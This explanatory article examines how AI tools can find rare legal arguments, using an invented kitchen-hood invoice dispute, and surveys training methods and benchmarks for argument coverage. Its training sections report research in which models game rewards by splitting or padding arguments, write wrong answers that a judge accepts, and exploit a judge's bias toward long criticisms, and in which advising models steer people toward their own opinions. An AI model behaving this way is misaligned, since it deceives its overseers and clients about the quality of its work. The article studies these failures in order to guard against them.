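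In the kitchen dispute, the schedule at the back of the contract rules out the argument about the 14-day limit. The contractor may have renewed the licence in time, so that needs checking. The certificate remains something to ask for.

### Rating merit without regard to rarity

The AI should now remove the counts, shuffle the remaining arguments and rate each one on its own. To avoid giving credit for surprise, it can estimate how likely the judge would be to accept each argument if the other side had a week to prepare a reply.

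An automated rating may also favour familiar arguments. Kim and colleagues had six automated evaluators compare essays with a shared main argument against essays with a unique one. All six favoured the shared arguments. The evaluator designed to score argument quality did so in 62% of debates when people had written the essays and 64% when models had. Common arguments may be better on average, and the study couldn't rule this out because it had no independent measure of quality. But an AI that rates the certificate low should have to name a weakness other than its being unusual.

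A lawyer's rating is worth paying for when the stakes are high, especially if the lawyer hasn't seen the AI's rating. For the kitchen dispute, suppose the ratings match the earlier figures of 50% for the argument about nightly cooking and 30% for the one about the certificate, if the certificate exists and covers the hood.

### The note to the client

The contractor then receives this note.

> Before you file anything more, I recommend checking whether you renewed your contractor's licence in time, because your quotation shows that it expired partway through the job. If you didn't, you could lose the whole claim, and in California the owner could also sue to recover the $42,000 you have received. Your renewal papers or the state's licence register should settle this. If you can't show that you renewed in time, I recommend talking to a lawyer before going further. This point didn't come up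 in 20 test runs of the owner's case, but a lawyer who handles building disputes may check licences routinely, and the judge may notice the date. If your licence was in order, your main argument is that the owner cooks in the kitchen every night. I think a judge is about as likely to accept it as not, and the owner will probably have an answer ready. A second argument came up in only one of 20 test runs of your case. An email suggests that the owner certified the finished work to the landlord to get money for the refit. I haven't seen the certificate. If it exists and covers the hood, I would give the argument about a 30% chance, even if the owner prepares for it. If it doesn't cover the hood, the argument is worth little. You need to decide whether to ask for the certificate, which will reveal the argument and may annoy the landlord. I left out the 14-day limit for reporting defects because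 the contract exempts ventilation equipment. You could also offer to fix the hood in return for prompt payment, which may be cheaper for both of you than a hearing.

The note reports the counts as test results and doesn't use them to predict what the owner's side will miss, since the owner may have a different AI or a good lawyer. It also describes an argument's rarity and strength separately, because a client who reads only that an argument is "novel and powerful" can't tell which of the two the AI has checked.

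The AI's own opinions may slant the note more than the case. The models in *Advising or Convincing?* showed almost no trace of their own opinions when they argued an assigned side, but steered people towards those opinions when they gave advice. One precaution is to have two fresh copies of the AI draft the note, telling one that the contractor is inclined to settle and the other that the contractor is inclined to sue. If their ratings differ, a person should review them.

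The contractor then chooses which arguments to use, and the AI drafts the filing or letter using only those. If the contractor drops the certificate argument to keep the landlord's goodwill, the AI shouldn't put it back, even if it rated the argument well.

### When to stop searching

A further search is worth its cost if

$$\text{chance of finding a useful argument} \times \text{gain in the chance of winning} \times \text{amount at stake} > \text{cost}$$

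Suppose a search has a 5% chance of finding an argument that adds 8 percentage points to the chance of winning $200,000. The search is then worth $800 (0.05 × 0.08 × $200,000), the price of two hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. In the $18,000 kitchen dispute, the same search is worth only $72. The cost of a search includes paying people to read and check the results, which will often cost more than running the AI.

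Dividing the number of arguments that appeared exactly once by the number of runs gives a rough estimate of how many new ones the next run will produce. (Ecologists use similar estimates for species that a survey has missed.) In the contractor's case, one argument appeared exactly once in 20 runs, so the estimate is 0.05 new arguments per run. If one new argument in five survives checking and adds 8 points, another run is worth about $14. That is well above what the computing costs, but it would pay for only a couple of minutes of a lawyer's time. The estimate applies only to more runs of the same prompt, so another method may still be worth trying when one stops producing new arguments.

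Searching for arguments on the owner's side can benefit the contractor beyond improving its chance of winning. If a search has a 2% chance of revealing a flaw in time to save the contractor $20,000, it is worth $400. A contractor with little money should therefore look for fatal problems first.

### Clients who cannot judge an unusual argument

When a contractor has no lawyer, the AI should explain what happens if the certificate argument fails. The contractor may have no idea whether the argument is sound, but they don't need to know any law to judge how much a lost customer or another month's delay would matter. Leaving the argument out would spare them a confusing choice but could lose them the case. If the AI decides for them, it takes away a choice that may affect their business.

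The AI should still make a recommendation. If the argument has passed the checks and would do little harm if it failed, the contractor can make it briefly after the familiar ones. If failure could bring a penalty or a counterclaim, the AI should advise against using the argument until a lawyer has reviewed it. An hour of legal advice may seem expensive in an $18,000 dispute, but the licence issue puts the full $60,000 at risk.

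Experienced clients can have the opposite problem. Everhard and Nuara warn that lawyers with a better but less common argument may abandon it because it sounds odd beside the AI's standard answer. These clients should see the document and the legal source before the AI's rating.

### Advice from two deal lawyers

Everhard and Nuara recommend four practices for law firms in an article on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. They founded Flatiron Law Group, which sells what they call "Talent First" legal work directed by senior lawyers, and helped build an AI platform for negotiation training. They have a commercial interest in the view that AI needs expensive experts, and they give no measurements of how well their practices work.

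The first way to find uncommon arguments is to ask a model for the strongest argument against the obvious answer. This costs almost nothing, and any firm can do it. Everhard and Nuara concede that it won't solve the problem alone, and that "nothing at the prompt layer will". That may be too pessimistic. Deng and colleagues got more variety from prompts than from people, although they tested this on fitness products, not legal arguments.

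They also advise firms to record their distinctive ways of analysing a deal and build them into training and software. This could supply arguments that public models tend not to produce, though a contractor working alone has no such records to draw on. A firm must also keep past clients' secrets out of the system, and it will develop blind spots of its own if it applies its favourite theories to every case.

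Their third practice is to sort work by how much harm standard answers would do, with AI handling routine contracts and experts reviewing the most valuable deals. The stopping rule supports putting more effort into matters where more is at stake. But a small matter can hide a large one, as the invoice dispute does, so every matter needs a quick search for fatal problems before anyone labels it routine.

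The last practice is to have junior lawyers analyse some matters without AI, compare their work with the AI's and then take it to a senior lawyer. Everhard and Nuara present this as training, but it is also the most promising of the four practices for finding missed arguments, because a junior who hasn't yet seen the AI's list is more likely to notice the expiry date on the quotation.

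## Training a model to cover more arguments

A careful user can get uncommon arguments out of a model by searching in several ways, but most people will ask once and read the first answer. A developer could help them by training the model to cover more of the arguments in a dispute without being asked. That means working against some of the training chatbots already receive.

### How training narrows the answers

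Developers first train a base model to predict an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and developers adjust the model to write more like the chosen answers. Often a separate program, called a reward model, learns from these choices and scores new answers.

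Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset to test their theory that raters favour familiar text. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer, the one a base model gives a higher probability, more helpful. Some of this preference may not be bias, since a typical answer can also be clearer.

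In their theory, the score for an answer is its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. The probability of an answer *y* after training is then

$$p_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma} \, e^{\,\text{usefulness}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here β is the strength of a penalty for drifting from the base model. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If β were also 0.57, γ would be 2, so an argument that began 8 times as likely as an equally useful one would end up 64 times as likely.

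Variety can disappear even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, according to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). Suppose six people in ten prefer argument A to argument B, and the base model produces the two equally often. With the usual way of turning votes into scores, and no bias towards typical text, the odds of A after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β. The model gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the vote, but 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

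A model can lose most of its output variety before preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through the same three training stages. One lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning and the other in preference training. A third version skipped both stages and kept at least 71% of the base model's variety, with a median of 94%. A developer who changes only the preference stage may therefore be acting after most of the variety is gone.

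### Do automatic evaluators mark down unusual arguments?

Developers increasingly let software do the rating. If that software scores common arguments higher, training on its scores will make the uncommon ones rarer still. All six evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested favoured shared arguments. The table gives the results for 102 of the newspaper debates. An argument counted as shared if another essay from the same group, human or AI, made it in the same debate, and as unique otherwise. Shared arguments won a debate if essays making them won most of their comparisons with essays making unique ones.

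| Evaluator | Debates won by shared arguments, human essays | Debates won by shared arguments, AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a reward model trained on human preferences | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several ratings | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| AI judge using the MT-Bench instructions | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| AI judge using WildBench checklists | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| AI judge of argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% |
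| Reward model for creative writing | 59.3% | 61.8% |

Every figure except the 59.3% was statistically significant. Writing style doesn't fully explain the preference, because Skywork also favoured the shared arguments when given only a short statement of each.

The unique arguments were not necessarily worse. Evaluators that learned from human choices may also have learned to favor familiar arguments. In addition, the percentages count debates rather than arguments, so unique arguments could win 40% of the comparisons in every debate and still lose every debate.

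On the other hand, when several writers independently make the same point, that is some evidence that it matters. A unique argument may be one that everyone else considered and rejected. Editors who want a range of opinions may also push some writers towards weak positions. In the kitchen dispute, eight of the nine new arguments from the wider search were wrong. An evaluator that rejected all nine would be right about those eight, but it would also teach the model to leave out the lapsed licence, which was the one correct argument.

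Automated evaluators are also biased by surface features, which makes them poor guides to merit. On average, the features that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined had a correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people.

One possible fix is to ask an AI judge which argument is more original, but a developer should first check that the judge can recognise nonsense. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested two families of small models at each stage of training, as both writers and judges of short stories. Training made the stories more predictable but barely changed how much the judges favoured predictable stories. It also made the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and the order in which they saw them. When asked which text was more creative, one trained judge chose a scrambled copy of a story over the story itself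 87% of the time. Larger models may do better.

### Scoring a whole set of arguments

If a model is rewarded for each answer separately, its safest policy is to give its best answer every time. In set reinforcement learning, as *Poly-EPO* (2026) defines it, the model instead produces several answers to one prompt, and each receives the same reward based on the whole set, so repeating a good answer doesn't increase the reward.

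Suppose lawyers have listed four sound arguments for the contractor in the kitchen dispute. The owner's nightly cooking is worth 5 points, the claim that a poor hood justifies only a small deduction is worth 4, the certificate is worth 3, and the owner's late changes are worth 2. Each argument earns points only once, and each unsupported argument loses 2 points. The argument about the 14-day limit for reporting defects is unsupported because the contract exempts ventilation equipment.

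| The model's three arguments | Score as a set | Total if scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of the cooking argument | 5 | 15 |
| Cooking, the certificate and the 14-day limit | 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 | 6 |
| Cooking, the small deduction and the certificate | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 12 |

Repetition ranks best of the three choices when arguments are scored separately, but worst when they are scored as a set. The set with an error beats the repetition by only one point, which seems about right because the set gives the contractor a second real argument, but someone has to catch the mistake.

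The size of the penalty determines how willing the model becomes to include uncertain arguments. If an argument worth *w* points has probability *p* of being sound, including it raises the expected score when *pw* > 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 2/(*w* + 2). For the certificate, the threshold is 40%. If the penalty were 6 points, the threshold would be 67%, and the model might learn to leave out anything it had to infer from one line in an email.

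### How a model could game the score

A model can split one argument into several. "The owner cooks there every night", "the restaurant earns money from the kitchen" and "the owner never closed for repairs" make much the same point, but poorly designed scoring software might match all three to the same entry on the lawyers' list and reward the model three times. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) faced this problem when they trained small models to present many perspectives on social questions in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They paired a perspective with a reference only if each was the other's best match, then removed both from the pool. Without that rule, the trained model's average score on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

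Padding can also raise the coverage score, because a longer list has more chances of a match. Fu and colleagues found that their model's answers kept getting longer unless they also rewarded the model for the share of its perspectives that were distinct. That reward had to stay small relative to the reward for coverage. When coverage counted five times as much as distinctness, the model scored 54.6 for coverage, and 97.7% of its perspectives were distinct. Equal weights raised the distinct share to 99.0% but cut coverage to 43.7.

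A vague argument such as "The owner has no good reason to withhold payment" can earn credit for several specific ones, because it sounds a little like everything on the contractor's list. *PRISM* (2026), which trains software to work out a model's instructions from its internal activity, uses a score that guards against this. The score rewards coverage, subtracts 0.4 times the rate of unsupported items, and penalises lists that are more than 1.5 times or less than half the length of the correct list. The lower limit discourages the software from merging many instructions into one safe item. For legal arguments, the developer could also credit only answers that name the document they rely on and say what follows from it. Whoever checks the citation needs the whole contract, because the 14-day limit will look well supported if they see only part of it.

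The hardest problem is how to score a sound argument that isn't on the list. If the lawyers missed the certificate, a model that finds it loses 2 points, and training teaches it to miss what the lawyers missed. If a copy of the model wrote the list, the reward may mostly reinforce the model's existing habits. The perspectives that Fu and colleagues call human references came from a language model, though people had reviewed them. A better rule is to score an unlisted argument zero at first, have a person review it if the documents support it, and add it to the list if it passes. This is slow, but each addition improves the scoring in every later round of training.

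### What has worked so far

Some methods keep the comparison of answers but change what the model learns from it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) promotes varied answers among the high-quality ones, with a setting that trades variety against quality. The method improved both in several creative writing tasks. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss of variety to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and splits that penalty into two parts that the developer can adjust separately. Models trained this way gave more varied answers and were more accurate on hard problems that allow repeated attempts. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) mentions a simpler change from earlier work, which is to let two similarly good answers tie. A lawyer who thinks the cooking and certificate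 arguments are equally strong would then not have to choose between them.

Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses software trained to detect whether two answers differ in meaning or only in wording, and rewards variety together with quality. On five tests of creative writing and following instructions, this method produced better and more novel answers than training on quality alone. In competition maths, it improved both the first answer and the chance that at least one of several answers was right. Rewarding variety therefore need not reduce quality, perhaps because a model that tries more approaches during training finds better ones.

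In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write several answers in one response and rewarded it for each distinct correct answer. Their medical test most resembles a legal dispute, because several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms and a good doctor wants to see them all. In that test, each model gave three diagnoses per patient.

| Training and prompt | Score for correct diagnoses | Accuracy of one answer |
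|---|---|---|
| Trained on single answers, asked three times | 0.62 | 50% |
| Trained on single answers, asked for a list | 0.67 | 42% |
| Trained on lists, asked for a list | 0.79 | 42% |

Training on lists improved coverage much more than the prompt alone did. The first diagnosis on the list was right less often than a single answer, but the same drop appeared when a model without the new training wrote a list, so the list format probably caused it. In coding, training on lists raised the accuracy of the first answer from 29% to 49%. A contractor who reads only the first argument could still be worse off with a model trained for coverage, which is a reason to rate the arguments separately before ordering them.

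Puri and colleagues also trained a version to state its confidence in each answer. Its penalty is the square of the gap between its confidence and the truth, averaged over the list. If it gives an argument a 30% chance of being sound, the penalty for that argument is 0.09 if it is unsound and 0.49 if it is sound. Honest estimates give the lowest penalty on average. The contractor's note depends on such estimates, but a developer would need many arguments with known outcomes to train a model to make them.

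A computer can test a program, and the medical dataset supplies the plausible diagnoses, but nobody has a complete list of the sound arguments in an invoice dispute. This is the main obstacle to using any of these methods in law. Past cases give a partial list, drawn from what the lawyers argued and what the judges accepted.

### Practising against a copy

Self-play doesn't require a list of arguments to cover. One model argues both sides, a judge picks a winner, and training reinforces whatever won. Because the two sides improve together, each keeps facing an opponent of similar skill.

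Training can strengthen only what the model tries. If a copy raises the lapsed licence in 2% of practice disputes, the contractor's side can ignore it without penalty in about 980 of every 1,000. A habit that both copies share can persist indefinitely because no opponent exploits it.

*Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in language games, including one in which two players trade resources. As a small model practised against itself, its training reward rose and its games grew longer, which suggested it was improving. But its win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, fell. The model's games against itself had begun to end the same way nearly every time. The training method learns from the difference between each result and the average, so it stops learning when all the results are the same.

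Their remedy tracks a short-term and a long-term average of the results. When the two agree and nearly all games end alike, the method treats training as stuck and gives extra weight to rare outcomes. In the trading game, the smaller of their two models then won 32% of games against three outside models, compared with 21% for the best earlier method. Nearly all of that gain came against the two Gemini models. Against GPT-5.1, it won 17.8% of games, while an earlier method had won 15.2%. Testing only against Gemini would have made the improvement look much more general than it was.

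A copy of a model can still be useful for criticising its answers, because two roles played by one model don't have to share every weakness. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. With an answer key in place of the judge, the solver's best accuracy was 77.3%.

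But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but some useful detail was lost. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They could check the solutions against known answers. In a legal dispute without a known answer, a developer might see the critic winning and wrongly conclude that it had become a better lawyer.

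*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) proposes another method, in which a model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate conversation, and then rules on the objection. The paper acknowledges that the reward doesn't by itself prevent the model from agreeing whenever its critic agrees. A model that does this will accept the 14-day argument if the critic overlooks the schedule at the back of the contract.

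### Why varied opponents help

Training against varied opponents exposes a model's blind spots more often. Suppose one practice opponent in ten works from a real lawyer's file and always checks whether the licence has expired, while the rest are copies of the model that raise the issue 2% of the time. The issue then comes up in 118 of every 1,000 disputes, compared with 20 if every opponent were a copy, so the model gets far more chances to learn to look for expiry dates.

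Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so using another company's model as the opponent adds less variety than it seems to. Old case files, specialist lawyers and opponents with different documents are better sources of variety. A developer can also plant a flaw in the case file and tell only one side about it, so that the other side loses if it doesn't find the flaw.

Training against a single strong opponent isn't enough either. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained models to haggle over prices. Imitating transcripts of self-play roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against one fixed, stronger model then brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the gains. They mainly blame the reward, which didn't distinguish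 a sensible refusal from a bad bargain, and recommend varied opponents and explicit penalties for deals that leave a party worse off than no deal.

Self-play can also teach a model to infer what its opponent knows or wants. *EpiAgent* (2026) trains one shared model to guess the other side's private information in bargaining and poker, and rewards guesses that predict the opponent's next moves. The trained model beat models without this training. But if a model practices only against copies of itself, it may learn to interpret their offers and misread those of a human who bargains differently.

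### Rewarding coverage or rewarding victory

In the example of the 14-day limit, copies of the model given the owner's papers find the exemption in only 5% of runs. If the 14-day argument succeeds whenever the other side misses the exemption, it wins 95% of the time against a copy, while the certificate wins 30% of the time. A reward for beating a copy therefore trains the contractor's AI to prefer the misleading 14-day argument. A reward for coverage gives 3 points for the certificate and subtracts 2 for the 14-day argument.

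Varied opponents reduce this distortion but don't remove it. If half the opponents are specialists who always find the exemption, the misleading argument still wins 47.5% of the time. A judge who has the whole contract and checks it would remove the incentive, as would a penalty that applies whether or not the other side notices.

Training the AI to beat a copy of itself also gives it little reason to warn its client. The copy raises the licence problem in only one dispute out of fifty, so ignoring it barely affects the AI's results in training, though it could cost the contractor $60,000. A list that covers the whole dispute can include the owner's arguments as well as the contractor's, and can give the licence 10 points because a lapse could defeat the claim. Under the earlier formula, the model should then mention a possible lapse even if it is only 17% sure.

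If both sides use the model, coverage training helps the judge too. In the earlier example, neither of the two copies noticed 26% of the errors, because each copy caught the hardest 30% only 7% of the time. If training raised that 7% to 50%, the share that neither copy noticed would fall to about 8%.

Rewarding coverage introduces its own distortions. It trains the model to list arguments, and a model that carries this habit into its drafting will file every argument it finds. The reward is the same whether the certificate comes first or last, and it doesn't teach the model which argument will persuade a judge or when to make an offer. It also limits the model to the range of arguments considered by the people who wrote the list used for grading.

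A developer can use each reward at the stage where it does less harm. Rewarding coverage suits the private search, where a long list takes the client some time to read but the judge never sees it. Rewarding success in front of a judge suits drafting, provided that the judge has the full file, the opponents vary, and the AI may use only arguments that have already passed the checks on fact and law. The AI then can't gain from the argument about the 14-day limit, because that argument never reaches the drafting stage.

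## Testing argument coverage and conduct

A model trained to cover more arguments may have learned only to write longer lists. A developer or a law firm can check by giving it disputes whose arguments people have already worked out, then counting how many of those arguments it finds and how many both it and its copy on the other side miss. The AI's conduct also needs testing, for example whether it stays honest and works just as hard when its opponent appears to be a copy of itself.

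### Choosing disputes the model has not read

A model that has read the judgment may remember the arguments instead of finding them, so the test should use disputes newer than the model's training. *BriefMe* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from U.S. Supreme Court briefs, checked for this with 168 briefs published after the models' training ended. Scores fell by only 0.7% on average when the models wrote headings for sections of a brief, and by 4.5% when they filled in a missing argument, so memory explains little of their success on these tasks.

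The relevant date for a test case is when its papers first became public. A judgment from last month may end a lawsuit that began three years ago, and the model may have been trained on the early briefs. A model with web access can also look up the result, so testers should turn search off or limit it to older sources. Unpublished arbitration files avoid both problems if the parties agree to their use. Invented disputes also avoid them, but they contain only what their author thought of.

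Testers also need to include ordinary disputes. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that the Supreme Court hears few routine contract cases and none that depend purely on state law. The kitchen dispute is a routine contract case that may depend on a state licensing law, so a good score on Supreme Court briefs would be weak evidence that a model can handle it.

### Building the reference list

Testers measure coverage against a reference list of the sound, relevant arguments in a dispute. The parties' briefs are a natural starting point, but they omit any arguments the lawyers missed. A judgment may add a point the judge noticed, though judges often discuss only what they need to decide the case. Dissents and appeal papers supply arguments that lost or came too late.

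Independent experts should then read the whole file, without using AI and before seeing the briefs. If the lawyers used the model under test to write their briefs, a list of arguments drawn from those briefs would make the model look more thorough than it is.

A person should read the judgments in full rather than rely on a model to extract their arguments. Kim and colleagues used a model to do this for the newspaper debates, and when one of them checked 30 human essays, the model had missed no substantial supporting argument. But judgments are longer and harder. *ARC* (2025), a study of how well models' summaries preserve arguments, found gaps for every model and more of them in legal opinions.

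For each argument, testers should record which side it helps, which document supports it and which party has that document. The contractor's AI shouldn't lose marks for failing to quote a certificate that only the owner has, but it can earn credit for telling the contractor to ask for it.

Even a careful list will be incomplete. In the Boston Review forums, five models were asked for variety, and only 27.6% of the main arguments they produced substantially matched one that a human had made. As in training, experts should add sound unlisted arguments to the list, but here they should do it without knowing who wrote them. Testers should then rescore every adviser. If an AI finds 24 of 40 listed points and the experts accept 4 more of its arguments, its coverage becomes 28 out of 44, or 64%. This correction favours whichever adviser gets the closest review, so experts should review every adviser's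 unlisted arguments equally closely.

### Deciding when two arguments are the same

The rule used earlier, that two arguments are the same if one reply would answer both, still leaves hard cases. Kim and colleagues' two human annotators had a kappa of 0.61 when they sorted pairs of arguments into four degrees of overlap, and 0.80 when they only had to decide whether the pair substantially matched. (Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

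Testers can score broad and narrow matches separately. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* counted a broad match when a simulated question touched some part of a legal issue from the real hearing, and a narrow match when it covered every part. The simulators scored only about half as high on narrow matches. In the kitchen dispute, "check the contractor's paperwork" might count as a broad match for the lapsed licence. But the contractor would not learn from it that the whole claim is at risk, so testers should require a narrow match for any point that could decide the case.

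In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise the same opinion in different words. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website that sorts debates into points for and against. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion five times in the style of Reddit comments. Twelve models then did three tasks, with 500 examples of each.

| Task | Best model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
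|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a rewritten opinion to the original | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Decide which side a mixed passage favours | 76.4% | 85.6% |

Counting the opinions in a passage was hard even for people, whose answers were off by about one on average. The twelve models usually counted too many. All of them failed on 47 of the passages, and 71.5% of their answers on those passages were too high, mostly because they counted a reworded opinion as a new one. Software that made the same mistake when counting arguments would reward an AI advocate for splitting one argument into several.

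When models matched an opinion to the wrong original, they usually chose a similar point on the same side. For example, they confused the claim that trophy hunting helps conservation with the claim that it benefits local communities. Concessions also caused errors. Of the 34 passages that every model assigned to the wrong side, 20 conceded something to one side before arguing for the other. Lawyers often make such concessions, as in "Although the hood is weak, the owner has used the kitchen every night."

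*PERSPECTRA* is useful for choosing the software that will do the matching, but it doesn't measure whether a model can find arguments. The models it tested include GPT-4o and several small open ones, so current models may well do better.

### Checking the automatic grader

Few testers can do all the matching by hand. Comparing 40 listed points with 100 answers of ten arguments each takes 40,000 comparisons, so another model usually does the grading. Testers should find out what that model overlooks before relying on it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that most research on AI graders tests whether they rank answers as people do, rather than what they overlook. A grader could rank ten briefs as a lawyer would and still miss the same false statement in all ten.

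Adding more graders may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that one grading model had gotten wrong with high confidence. The three models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. Some of these may not be real errors, since the scoring instructions may have clearly supported an answer that the human raters didn't give.

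*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) investigated why models miss the same things. Four models searched 15,600 annual reports for numerical limits in companies' loan terms, such as a cap on debt. Two stronger models then read a sample of the reports in full. Of 220 reports in which all four models had found nothing, 16 contained a limit. Gun estimates that all four models missed about one in eight of the reports that contained a limit.

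In none of the 16 reports had the models overlooked a clause that they had been given and told to record. In five, the software hadn't included the clause in the passages it selected for them. Most of the others involved clauses that the instructions didn't ask for or the counting rules excluded. In one report, all four models found the clause, but the software rejected their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break.

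A legal test can fail in the same way, for example if none of the graders receives the schedule at the back of the contract. Testers who check only the verdicts that graders disagree on will miss this. Someone with the complete file should also read a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the error rate among unanimous verdicts is probably below 3%.

People make unreliable graders too. Woo and colleagues hired experts to rate headings for briefs, but found their ratings inconsistent and some of their reasons so generic that AI might have written them. One of the researchers, who had a relevant background, then scored the experts' and the AI grader's ratings for fairness. When the task was to fill in missing arguments, the AI grader averaged 4.9 out of 5 and the experts between 3.1 and 4.3. These scores are one person's view of a grader that the same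 team built, but they are a good reason to supervise paid experts and ask them to cite the page behind each rating.

### A paired test

The main test gives both sides the same model and counts the points that both copies miss. Suppose the reference list for a dispute has 40 relevant points that either side had reason to notice, because the supporting documents were available to both. Each side's AI has the same time and budget, and receives only its own client's file. The results below are invented.

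| | Owner's AI finds it | Owner's AI misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's AI finds it | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Contractor's AI misses it | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Each AI covers 24 of the 40 points (60%), and both miss the same 14. If their misses were independent, both would miss 40 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 points on average. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because two independent AIs that each found 24 points would have about 14.4 in common, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and these two have 22. This overlap corresponds to a correlation of 0.79 in the earlier formula for joint misses.

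The correlation alone doesn't show whether the shared model caused the misses, since some points may be hard for everyone. A lawyer who works on the same file without AI can help settle this. Suppose the lawyer also finds 24 points, including 8 of the 14 that both copies missed, and that the lawyer and the contractor's AI have only 7 missed points in common. Most of the points that both copies missed could evidently be found, and a party who wants an independent check would do better with this lawyer than with a second copy. If the lawyer had found only one or two of the 14, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

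Testers should repeat the test on many disputes, because a single odd file could produce these numbers. They should also add a rival company's model as a third comparison. Each test should cover both a single answer and a full search, since a wider search may raise each AI's coverage without reducing the share of misses the two have in common.

### Why overlap can make coverage look complete

Reference lists are expensive, so a tester may hope to estimate the number of missing arguments from how much the two AIs' lists overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, using a method called capture-recapture. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to an 1896 estimate of fish in a Danish fjord and notes that it applies to any search by two or more people or agents. Suppose someone catches 24 fish, tags them and puts them back. If 12 of the next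 24 fish caught have tags, about half of all the fish are tagged, so there are about 48.

In general, if two searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ items and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For the two AIs, this formula gives a total of 24 × 24 / 22, or about 26 points, when there are actually 40. Together they have found 26 different points (24 + 24 − 22), so the estimate makes their coverage look complete even though they have missed 14 points, more than a third of the total. A more refined formula, which *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) uses for a different problem, gives 26.4, which is no better.

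Both formulas assume independent searches. The owner's AI found 22 of the 24 points that the contractor's AI found, and the calculation assumes that it finds all other points at the same rate, but it found only 2 of the remaining 16. Two advisers' lists will therefore appear more complete when the advisers are more alike.

Epidemiologists face this problem when they count cases of disease. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* compares doctors' reports with laboratory records to estimate the total number of cases. If the same cases tend to appear in both, the estimate is too low and reporting looks more complete than it is. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because two aren't enough to show whether they depend on each other.

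The lawyer can be the third source. The AIs' combined list has 26 points, the lawyer's has 24, and 16 are on both, so the estimated total is 26 × 24 / 16 = 39, close to the true total of 40. This estimate depends on the lawyer not having read the AIs' lists first.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the grader misses 4 of the 22 shared points, the estimate rises to 24 × 24 / 18 = 32, which is closer to 40 only because two mistakes partly cancel. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that errors inflate the estimate even when one list is complete. If an AI offers 30 arguments, of which 24 match a complete list of 40, the formula gives 50, ten more than actually exist.

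More elaborate statistics can't recover what all the advisers miss. Gun fitted a standard model that infers the truth from how several raters agree. For a report in which all four had found nothing, the model estimated the chance of a missed limit at below 1 in 10,000, while reading the reports gave an estimate of about 5%.

### What current benchmarks find

*BriefMe* comes closest to testing whether a model detects a missing legal argument. Woo and colleagues removed one heading from a brief's table of contents and asked models to restore it. When they marked the gap, an AI grader gave the best models' headings 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the lawyers' own. When they left the gap unmarked, Llama-3.1-70B located it in only 18 of 100 tables, and its headings for those 18 averaged 2.8. It flagged a missing heading every time, but a model that always did so, whether or not one was missing,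 would have scored equally well.

Nobody tells an advocate's AI that the licence is the missing point, so it faces the unmarked version. Llama-3.1-70B is an old model, and newer ones may have narrowed this gap.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, studied the variety of views in groups of AI agents. The study included 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. Eleven set-ups used models from five families, separately or mixed. The agents rated statements about the topic and ranked policy options at the start and end of each run, and in two thirds of the runs they held a discussion in between.

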